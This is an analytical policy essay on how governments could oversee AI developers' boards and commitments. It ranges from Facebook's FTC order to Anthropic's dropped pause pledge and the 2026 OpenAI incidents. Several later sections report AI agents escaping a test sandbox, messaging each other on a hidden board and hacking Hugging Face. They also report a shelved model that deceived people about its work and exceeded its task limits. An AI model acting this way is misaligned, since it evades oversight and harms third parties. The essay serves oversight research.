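In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) got tougher terms from Facebook, now Meta, because it had a large claim to settle. It alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 consent order on privacy. That order had relied on an outside assessor, the accounting firm PwC. In 2017 PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective, although Facebook had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about millions of its users. The FTC therefore wanted changes to the board as well as a $5 billion penalty.

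The new order, which lasts 20 years, required Facebook to create a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and removing one takes a supermajority, so Mark Zuckerberg cannot dismiss a member by himself. The privacy committee also approves the company's privacy compliance officers, and only the privacy committee can remove them.

The FTC must approve the outside assessor and can remove it. The assessor has to gather and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and it reports to the committee every quarter. Every quarter, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also each certify to the FTC that the privacy programme meets the order's requirements. Anyone who signs a false certificate risks personal civil and criminal penalties.

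Personal certification would suit an AI developer well. If a company cut short the testing it had promised, the chief executive would have to report the failure or sign a false statement. Before signing, a sensible chief executive would ask the head of testing to sign a similar statement, and she would ask the same of her staff, so each of them would have a reason to check. OpenAI's memorandum has no similar requirement and doesn't provide for an assessor whom the state can reject. However, Facebook's committee oversees a programme and has no express veto over a product, so OpenAI's committee is stronger when someone wants to release a product.

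In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had again failed to comply with the order, and had misled parents about who could contact their children through its Messenger Kids app. The new assessor did better than PwC, as the FTC reported that it had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC then proposed to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied. Meta went to court to challenge the FTC's power to change the order. A government that wants the power to halt products should therefore obtain it in the original bargain, when the company still needs the settlement.

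The settlement also raised the problem of who pays. Two of the FTC's five commissioners dissented, partly because it did not hold Zuckerberg personally responsible and released Facebook from other claims. Shareholders later sued in Delaware, alleging that the directors had agreed to such a large penalty to protect him. The case settled in 2025, for $190 million according to press reports. The shareholders never proved their allegation, but a controlling shareholder does have an incentive to offer the company's money, most of which belongs to other people, to avoid giving up any of his own control.

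### Directors whom the government approves

A company that does classified work for the American government needs a security clearance for its premises. If a foreign owner could influence the company, the Defense Department normally grants the clearance only after the owner accepts limits on its power. BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, runs its large American subsidiary under one such arrangement, called a special security agreement.

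Under such an agreement, the parent can put its own representatives on the subsidiary's board, but outside directors must outnumber them. The outside directors are American citizens with no previous ties to the parent, and the department must approve them. They and the directors who are cleared officers of the subsidiary form a permanent committee that oversees the protection of secrets and compliance with export law. The parent still receives the profits and has a say in ordinary business.

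A proxy agreement goes further by having approved American citizens exercise the foreign owner's votes and run the subsidiary almost as if it were independent. The owner keeps its financial interest and a say in a few exceptional matters, such as selling or dissolving the business.

These agreements work because a company that broke one would lose its classified contracts. A similar bargain could offer frontier developers classified work or information about foreign attempts to steal their models. An approved director with a clearance could learn about a threat that officials would never describe to an ordinary board. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest a similar exchange, in which developers accept a few government appointees in return for lighter regulation.

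An approved director's power depends on who controls the rest of the company. One such director on Anthropic's seven-member board would see the board's papers and could argue against a release, but would need three more votes to stop it. At SpaceX, even a board made up entirely of approved directors could not remove Musk as chief executive. Only a proxy agreement would end his control, because it would take away his votes while leaving him the profits. Foreign owners accept these agreements to enter a market. Musk already has access to the market, so a government would have to offer or threaten something very large to get him to agree.

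The approved directors also have the narrow task of protecting the state's secrets. An AI version would need to give them a duty to people outside the company as well. Otherwise they might guard a dangerous model against spies but not object when the company released it to customers.

### Golden shares

In June 2025 Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase on national security grounds, but President Trump allowed it after the companies signed a security agreement and gave the government a golden share. The share lets the government appoint one director and veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, moving production or jobs abroad, cutting the promised investment and, for some years, closing certain plants. Trump or a person he chooses holds the veto while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce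 departments hold it afterwards.

In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to press reports, the commerce secretary told the company that the administration would use its veto, and the company dropped the plan, so the veto was not needed. But the purpose was to protect jobs in one town, and the connection with national security was weak.

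A golden share in an AI developer could give a government a veto over irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, selling them, reincorporating under another state's law or weakening the safety committee. The veto would bind a controlling shareholder as firmly as it would bind many small ones. But it could not make a company run a test or fix its monitoring. If the veto also covered the release of every advanced model, it would amount to a licensing system without published criteria, controlled by whichever politician held the share.

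European governments have less freedom to do this. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, because its broad power of approval deterred investors from other member states. On the same day it upheld Belgium's special rights over gas networks, because Belgium could object only to decisions about particular strategic assets, within fixed time limits, and for stated reasons that a court could review. If France wanted a golden share in Mistral, it would probably have to accept similar limits. They would be good practice for the United States too, since time limits and judicial review would make it harder to use a golden share to put political pressure on a company.

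China uses small stakes for a different purpose. In 2021, a state-linked investor bought 1% of ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Weibo, a social media company, disclosed a similar arrangement in one of its subsidiaries, which gave the investor a veto over certain decisions about content and future financing. These stakes are in subsidiaries rather than the listed or foreign-registered parent, so they don't appear in the parent's list of shareholders.

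A 1% stake would give its owner little leverage over a company without other powers. Chinese regulators can already suspend an app or hold back a model, so the director mainly gives them earlier information and a say before a decision becomes public. Democracies could also place directors on boards, but they should be reluctant to give them the same scope. Having a government director review what a chatbot may say about elections would threaten free speech and would probably be unconstitutional in the United States.

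### State equity and public ownership

A government can also become an ordinary investor. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with money it had already promised as grants. The stake gave it very little control, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration 5% of their equity, according to Not For Private Gain. Such a stake would not give the government much control, because it could not outvote OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's founders. A government that wants a say in model releases should bargain for specific rights and treat the size of its stake as a separate question.

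OpenAI has not explained where its own 5% would come from, and the coalition worries that the nonprofit might have to provide it. If the company issued new shares until the government held 5%, every existing holder's stake would shrink in proportion, and the nonprofit's would fall from the 26% it held at the restructuring to 24.7%. If the nonprofit handed over the shares itself, its stake, which already serves a public purpose, would fall to 21%, while Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing.

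The best argument for a public stake is that it would give the public a share of the growth in profits from AI without a new tax each year. If AI systems come to do much of the work that people now do for pay, profits could grow while wages, and the taxes on them, shrink. Sam Altman made a similar case in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), proposing that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their value, in the form of shares, to a fund owned by all adult citizens.

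The safety argument for full public ownership is stronger. Limited liability can make a reckless release worth the risk for private owners. A government that owned the whole company would receive the same profit, but its citizens would bear much of the damage, so it would have good reason to refuse. A 5% stake does not have this effect. The government should care about its citizens whether or not it owns shares, so the stake only gives it a further reason to favor the release, a twentieth of the profit.

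The main objection is that a government that owns shares in a company has a reason to regulate it leniently. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported for Anthropic's share offering, a 5% stake would be worth $75 billion. If officials ordered the company to withdraw its best model and the share price fell by a fifth, the Treasury would lose $15 billion on paper. Nobody would see the disaster that the order had prevented. Officials might also be tempted to regulate rivals more harshly if the state had no shares in them.

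The United States has tried combining the roles of developer and regulator. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and, from the 1950s, regulated its safety. Critics came to think that the commission put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress split it and gave safety to a separate regulator. That regulator largely lacked authority over the government's own weapons plants. At Hanford in Washington State, one of the largest, decades of production left radioactive waste that the government is still cleaning up. Public ownership had removed the profit motive there, but military urgency did much of the same damage. A state that believed it was racing another to build advanced AI might treat its own developer's safety committee no better than an impatient investor would.

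Supporters of state equity can answer that the American government already takes 21% of most corporate profits in tax, which is a bigger interest than a 5% shareholding. But a tax applies to every company at the same rate, so it gives officials less reason to prefer one developer to another. If all the leading developers gave the government 5% of their shares, officials would still have a reason to protect them from a start-up or a free model that undercut them. Lawmakers could put the shares in an independent fund whose managers have no contact with the safety regulator, though the more complete that separation is, the less control the shares give the government.

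## Whether boards keep their commitments under pressure

Officials can judge how reliable a board's promise is only once it has become hard to keep. That has happened in public only a few times at the frontier developers. The best documented case is still from November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within five days.

### Five days at OpenAI

On paper, the six directors of the charity that controlled OpenAI were in a very strong position. OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Two of the directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chairman. The other four had enough votes to dismiss a chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher.

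Toner recalls in Fortune (2024) that Altman always had an innocent explanation for whatever worried the board, until all four directors concluded that they could not trust what he told them. They had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever later testified that he had set out the case against Altman in a 52-page memo, which relied heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

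On Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, and Sutskever told him he was fired. The board's public statement said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the firing minutes before the public did. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned that evening, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

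Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. Many staff had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. The directors gave no fuller explanation.

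Altman came back to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe this as an offer to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, where many of OpenAI's best engineers would probably have gone too.

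By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. According to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志, Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after he had told Altman he was fired.

Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back as chief executive, but not as a director. Of the four who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Microsoft then obtained a non-voting seat, which it later gave up.

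Toner told the Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had also pressed her to give way during the crisis, arguing that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*, reports that she called this an intimidation tactic. The argument was legally weak, because a charity's directors owe their duty to its mission, which might in some circumstances require them to let the business fail. But four part-time directors had to weigh it over a weekend, with nearly the whole staff against them.

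### Whether the structure or the directors failed

Some people conclude from this that nonprofit control doesn't work. The directors used their legal power and lost, because the people and computers that made OpenAI valuable could go elsewhere. Toner and McCauley themselves came to a similar view in an essay for The Economist. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) summarises the essay as arguing that OpenAI's self-government was not enough without regulation.

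Others blame the directors. The journalist Kara Swisher thought they had no legitimate reason to doubt Altman's candour, and wrote that "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery". Marcus replies in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that later evidence has supported the board. He may well be right about Altman, but a board can have good grounds for a dismissal and still prepare for it badly. The directors had not warned Microsoft or lined up a permanent successor. They had expected the senior executives to support them, since some of those executives had brought the complaints. TIME (2024) describes how the campaign to reinstate Altman gained strength while the directors kept silent about their reasons. Even Shear reportedly threatened to leave unless they showed him their evidence.

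Better preparation would have helped, but probably not enough. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence against Altman as well as anyone did, but both signed the letter once the company seemed likely to collapse. Publishing the memo on Friday might have won over some commentators and a few investors, but it would not have made the staff's shares safe or Microsoft's offer less attractive. A board that dismisses a popular founder needs some way to keep the company running afterwards, and OpenAI's charter did not give its directors one.

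An ordinary company's board can face the same pressure. Jensen Huang left as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026 after press reports about his personal conduct, and several investors urged the board to reconsider, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Industry ‘will be fine’ after Jensen Huang’s ouster from Nvidia*. President Trump supported the investors. No charity controls Nvidia, so such campaigns are not unique to OpenAI's old structure.

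Toner said that same month that she would "of course" vote to dismiss Altman again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), which reports her interview on the podcast Decoder, also gives her answer about whether Altman can be trusted. She thinks people are in a bad position if their hopes depend on any single person being trustworthy, and she wants different structures that involve more people. Her own experience is a reason to ask for more than that, because the four people who agreed to dismiss him in 2023 had different backgrounds and acted under a structure designed for the purpose, but still lost.

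Outsiders cannot fully check either side's account of Altman. The new board had a law firm review his dismissal, then announced in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal and gave him back his board seat. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not shared the reviewers' report, even inside the company, or explained how they reached that conclusion.

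### Two attempts to score the promises

Most promises are never tested by a crisis like this, so researchers have looked for evidence in what companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the sixteen companies that accepted President Biden's eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. For each question, a company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

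The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%). Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned about eight of the 48 points available to all sixteen companies.

A score of zero in this study can mean that a company broke a commitment or only that it didn't disclose what it did. The companies had promised to publish their conduct under only one of the eight commitments, and security teams have good reason not to reveal how they protect model weights. Some signatories also train few models of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would prove compliance.

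High scores are hard to interpret too. Many of the promised actions take little effort, and a company might have taken them without promising anything. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of very capable AI. OpenAI later disbanded the team, and Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received that much. One of the 30 questions, whether a company advances safety research, would not detect this, because a company can publish plenty of research while giving the team that does it less computing power than it promised.

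*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) examined whether the promises are specific enough that a company could break them. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

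Copying the best practices would have given a company 75% on governance, but the median was 20%, the widest gap in any area. Immature science is unlikely to explain this, since appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new discovery. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for actions as serious as pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. Several judged a model's risk relative to what competitors had already released. Under that standard, if one company weakens its safeguards, its rivals can weaken theirs without breaking any promise, and the first company can then cite those changes to justify weakening its own again.

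These scores rate companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. The benchmark is also demanding, and one of the evaluators, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the work it came from. But the vagueness matters in California, where a developer must now follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic pays SpaceX for about 35 minutes of computing power. They also note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

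Neither study observed a company choosing between a promise and something it badly wanted. Observing that choice requires following a single promise over several years.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised that if it became able to build more powerful models before the required safeguards were in place, it would pause training or delay release until they were. This was the most demanding promise any large developer had made, and other companies copied the policy's general design.

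Anthropic then made its promise easier to keep. From October 2024, its policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before first applying its stricter security standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed that standard so that it no longer had to protect against certain insiders who already had access to sensitive systems. Anthropic did apply the standard to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require it. Its record up to then was mixed, though better than a pessimist would have expected.

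In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the general pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while rivals continued. The company also said that its thresholds had proved hard to measure, that governments had not acted as it had hoped, and that no developer could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It offered public safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models in place of the pledge.

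Suppose three developers are equally advanced and each finds that its next model might help someone build a biological weapon. Under the 2023 pledge, Anthropic would stop and the other two might continue. If all three adopted the 2026 policy, none would stop, because none has a significant lead. Anthropic's defenders can fairly answer that the world is not much safer if only Anthropic stops. But the new condition lets Anthropic continue in a close race, when commercial pressure is greatest, and Anthropic itself judges how close the race is.

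Chris Painter of METR thought the change showed that safety methods were falling behind the models' abilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no moment at which anyone had to raise the alarm. The newsletter Transformer called the change the end of voluntary pauses.

Anthropic's later conduct weakens its argument that governments should do what one company cannot. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticises the draft federal bill that the company circulated in 2026. Under the draft, an order to halt a model would expire after 45 days, and to renew it officials would have to prove their whole case again. They would also have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. States could no longer require developers to publish safety plans or obtain independent evaluations. Anthropic had given up its own commitment to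 halt because it wanted one that applied to all developers, so it might have been expected to propose a power to halt models that officials could use.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge before the hardest case arrived, through a procedure that required the board's approval, and so never openly broke it. Directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust became a majority of the board only in April, two months later. The decision therefore can't settle whether a board controlled by the trust would have kept the pledge, but it does show that the pledge did little to bind the company while the people who had made it could remove it.

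### The restraint of 2026

Six months after giving up its general pledge, Anthropic paused part of its training anyway. OpenAI held back even more, including a model it had nearly finished preparing for sale. These decisions are the best evidence for those who defend self-regulation by developers, because no statute or court order required them.

| Decision | What came before it | Who announced or explained it | Directors' known part |
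|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | The company | None made public |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its disclosure that its models had breached three organisations | The company | None made public |
| OpenAI halts training of its most capable models in September | An agent evades network restrictions during training | The company | None made public |
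| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | Poor results in its own safety tests | Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems | None made public |

Management appears to have made all four decisions. No public account describes a board or safety committee voting on any of them, let alone ordering one over an executive's objection. The pauses followed security failures that regulators, customers and the press had already noticed, so outside pressure probably contributed, though the companies could have chosen milder responses.

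OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the danger reached the public. The model was better than its predecessor at long tasks without human help. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's story, the model was also more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. The company announced the decision to shelve it a day before its annual developer conference, where it usually likes to present new products.

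CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a trade-off between staying within a task's limits and giving up too easily. This seems encouraging, because OpenAI ran the tests and accepted the bad results at an awkward moment.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back too. A business that pays for an AI agent does not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. The faults that held back GPT-6.1 Astra would have hurt customers first, so stopping it was both cautious and good product management. A board would face a harder test with a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people, for example by making a pathogen easier to design.

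OpenAI also gave up less than its announcement suggested. It had introduced two other models the week before and said that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, published 52 days after OpenAI shelved the model, lists a successor called GPT-6.2 Astra as already available. A delay of seven or eight weeks can still cost a large developer a lot of revenue, and it may have been long enough to fix the problem, but it is much shorter than the open-ended pause that Anthropic once promised.

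### An appeal to the safety committee

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they accuse the company of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders, and fear it may retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies all of this and says they mishandled sensitive information.

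OpenAI's dispute with three researchers who lost their jobs is hard to judge from outside. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher, and that some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear. Any developer would investigate that. But the three had also been warning colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable and harder to understand, and they say nobody gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

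In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni take their complaint to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They argue that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The committee relies on those colleagues for information, so it has its own reason to investigate, even if management was right about the three. A published finding, whichever side it favoured, would be some evidence that the committee acts independently.

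The letter also mentions a petition for slower development that 394 OpenAI employees had signed. In 2023 the staff forced the board to reinstate a chief executive it did not trust. A board that wanted to delay a dangerous model in 2026 might have the support of several hundred employees. But signing a petition is much easier than giving up valuable shares, so it is uncertain how many would keep supporting the board.

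### Musk v. OpenAI

If directors abandon a promise, somebody might still enforce it in court. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, tried to do this. He argued that the other founders had taken his donations on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a charity working for the public, and had then built a business that enriched them and Microsoft. OpenAI denied that there was any such binding agreement and pointed out that Musk now owned a competitor.

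Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case that June and sued again in federal court in August. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Musk had no single signed contract containing the promise he was suing over, so he relied on emails and other communications among the founders. The judge thought it a toss-up whether these were enough. But she took the underlying complaint seriously and offered an early trial.

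The trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026. By then Musk's main claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by accepting money for a particular charitable purpose and using it for another. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal.

The jury decided only that this plaintiff had sued too late. Although the result is sometimes taken as proof that OpenAI's founding promises had no legal force, the trial left open whether they had created a trust that an earlier plaintiff could have enforced. The two attorneys general got enforceable terms from OpenAI in 2025 without having to prove that such a trust existed, because the company still needed them not to object.

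The case also showed how hard it is to time a lawsuit over a mission. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages, starting with a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. A donor who sues at the first stage may have little harm to show, but waiting until the change is unmistakable may mean missing the deadline to sue. The timing problem would be worse for a promise about dangerous models, because a judgment two years after a release could not undo the release.

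### What would settle the question

The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested without meeting resistance are still the closest thing to a recorded use of stop authority. If managers respected the committee, they would accept its requests and seldom bring it a reckless proposal, which would produce a record like this. The record would look the same if the committee only asked for what managers were willing to do anyway, and no public evidence yet shows which explanation is right.

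A real disagreement with management would show whether a board keeps its commitments under pressure. The most useful record would show that management proposed a release in writing, that the board's committee refused it, how much the company expected to lose, and that the refusal held. It should also show what happened to the directors afterwards. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, and most of the directors who voted to remove him left the board within days.

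Evidence that a chief executive released a model despite a safety committee's objection would be just as valuable, and would count heavily against self-government, at least at that company. Companies have strong reasons to announce the models they hold back and to keep quiet about the warnings they override. Officials who counted only announcements would therefore judge companies too favourably, so they should ask for every formal objection made over a fixed period and the outcome of each.

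Some evidence of whether boards keep their commitments may be available soon. California's attorney general could ask directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, at his regular meetings with them, whether they have ever refused something management wanted. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote when he joined the safety committee in September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". If his committee refused a release that Altman had requested in writing, and its members still had their seats a year later, the case for letting boards bind themselves would be much stronger.

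## Whether governments can find out what they need to know

A government cannot judge a board's decisions without knowing what they were. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best case for assessing how much governments can learn, because OpenAI, Hugging Face, outside researchers and several governments have all investigated it.

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of hacking problems to measure how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and the other was a research prototype it never meant to sell. Copies of the models, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, worked as agents in a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents began leaving messages for each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between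 11 and 13 July. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

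### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which the company published on 26 August.

| Who | When | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| A team inside OpenAI | Around 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and some agents were reaching the internet without permission |
| On-call security staff | 27 June | Suspicious network activity came from agents in the hacking tests |
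| Incident responders | 5 July | Somebody or something had taken over a shared internal system |
| Hugging Face | By 16 July | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| OpenAI's investigators | 20 July | OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible |
| The public | 16 and 21 July | First the break-in, then OpenAI's part in it |
| State officials | 21 July, as far as is publicly known | What the public learned |
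| OpenAI's executives | No date published | Staff reported to them regularly once the response was under way |
| OpenAI's directors | No date published | Unknown |

On 27 June the on-call staff traced the activity to agents using the message board, and advised that the tests did not need to stop. When responders dealt with a second alarm on 5 and 6 July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance. A regulator who asked those leaders on 6 July whether agents were secretly communicating could have received an honest but wrong answer. Penalties for lying to officials would not have helped, because the people who knew about the board had not told the leaders whom an official would have asked.

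The decision of 27 June looks bad now, but suspicious network activity is less alarming in a test of hacking skills than elsewhere. For a government, the more important point is that on-call staff, whom no charter names, apparently made the decision. In its plan to prevent another incident, OpenAI promises to clarify who can decide to pause or end an activity when its models misbehave, which suggests this was unclear before.

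OpenAI was also slow to learn about the attack itself. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests, according to KQED. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it learned that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

OpenAI describes the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee as independent oversight and writes that its repairs went through its usual safety governance. It does not say when any director learned of the message board, the July alarm or the attack. The committee's members could not have used their powers to prevent the break-in if nobody told them until 20 July, but if they were told in June, it is unclear why they let the tests continue.

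California's reporting law did not fill the gap. Jonathan Snow, an official in the state's emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena, two legal commentators, argue that the incident shows the need for better duties to share information. OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for announcing its own role, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation.

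### Eighty incidents and twenty-seven

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

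IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that the larger figure does not mean OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. An incident might be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an agent taking over a server. An official who has only the total cannot tell whether the 53 or more incidents that OpenAI did not disclose were mostly trivial or included some of the worst.

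Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, 47 days before he sued. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, he received almost nothing that would identify a decision-maker. Messages to outsiders show what the company chose to tell them, but an engineer's request to stop a test, and the reply, would be in internal messages.

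OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. But OpenAI did not disclose all of its incidents, which weakens its claim to transparency. Pusateri also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI when every major developer has found the same problem. He has a point, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, and nobody outside those companies knows how many smaller incidents they have had. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If states sue only the developer that counts its failures and discloses the total, the others will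 learn to count less carefully.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. The order would include requirements for monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations and pay civil penalties. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case the day after the filing.

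### Why the suit names both the Foundation and the company

The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and the state can add up to 100 others later. An order against OpenAI Group PBC alone might not bind the Foundation, which is supposed to supervise the company and made the 2025 agreement with California.

Suing both should help the state gather evidence. In a California civil case, one party can send written questions to another, which must answer them under oath. An organization that is not a party does not have to answer such questions, although the state can subpoena its documents and question its staff. Bonta's lawyers can therefore ask the Foundation directly when each member of the Safety and Security Committee first heard about agents escaping from tests. However, the complaint refers to the two defendants together as "OpenAI", and the state will still have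 to prove what each did.

Other officials have also had to consider OpenAI's corporate structure. In its subpoena of August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defines OpenAI to include the Foundation, five other named entities, and all their board members, parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. OpenAI Group PBC, the company at the centre of the case, is not named and falls under the subpoena only as an affiliate. The general wording probably prevents any harm, but a less careful definition could have given the company a reason to withhold documents.

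### What each legal power can extract

| Power | Who has it | What it can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena before a lawsuit | State attorneys general, including those of California, Delaware and Alabama | Existing documents and, depending on state law, written answers or testimony | If the company resists, the state has to go to court |
| Discovery during a lawsuit | California, now that it has sued | Internal messages, sworn answers, and testimony from staff and directors | It can take months or years and must relate to the claims |
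| Federal investigative demand | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, written reports and sworn testimony, from several developers at once | The FTC's consumer-protection powers generally exclude genuine charities |
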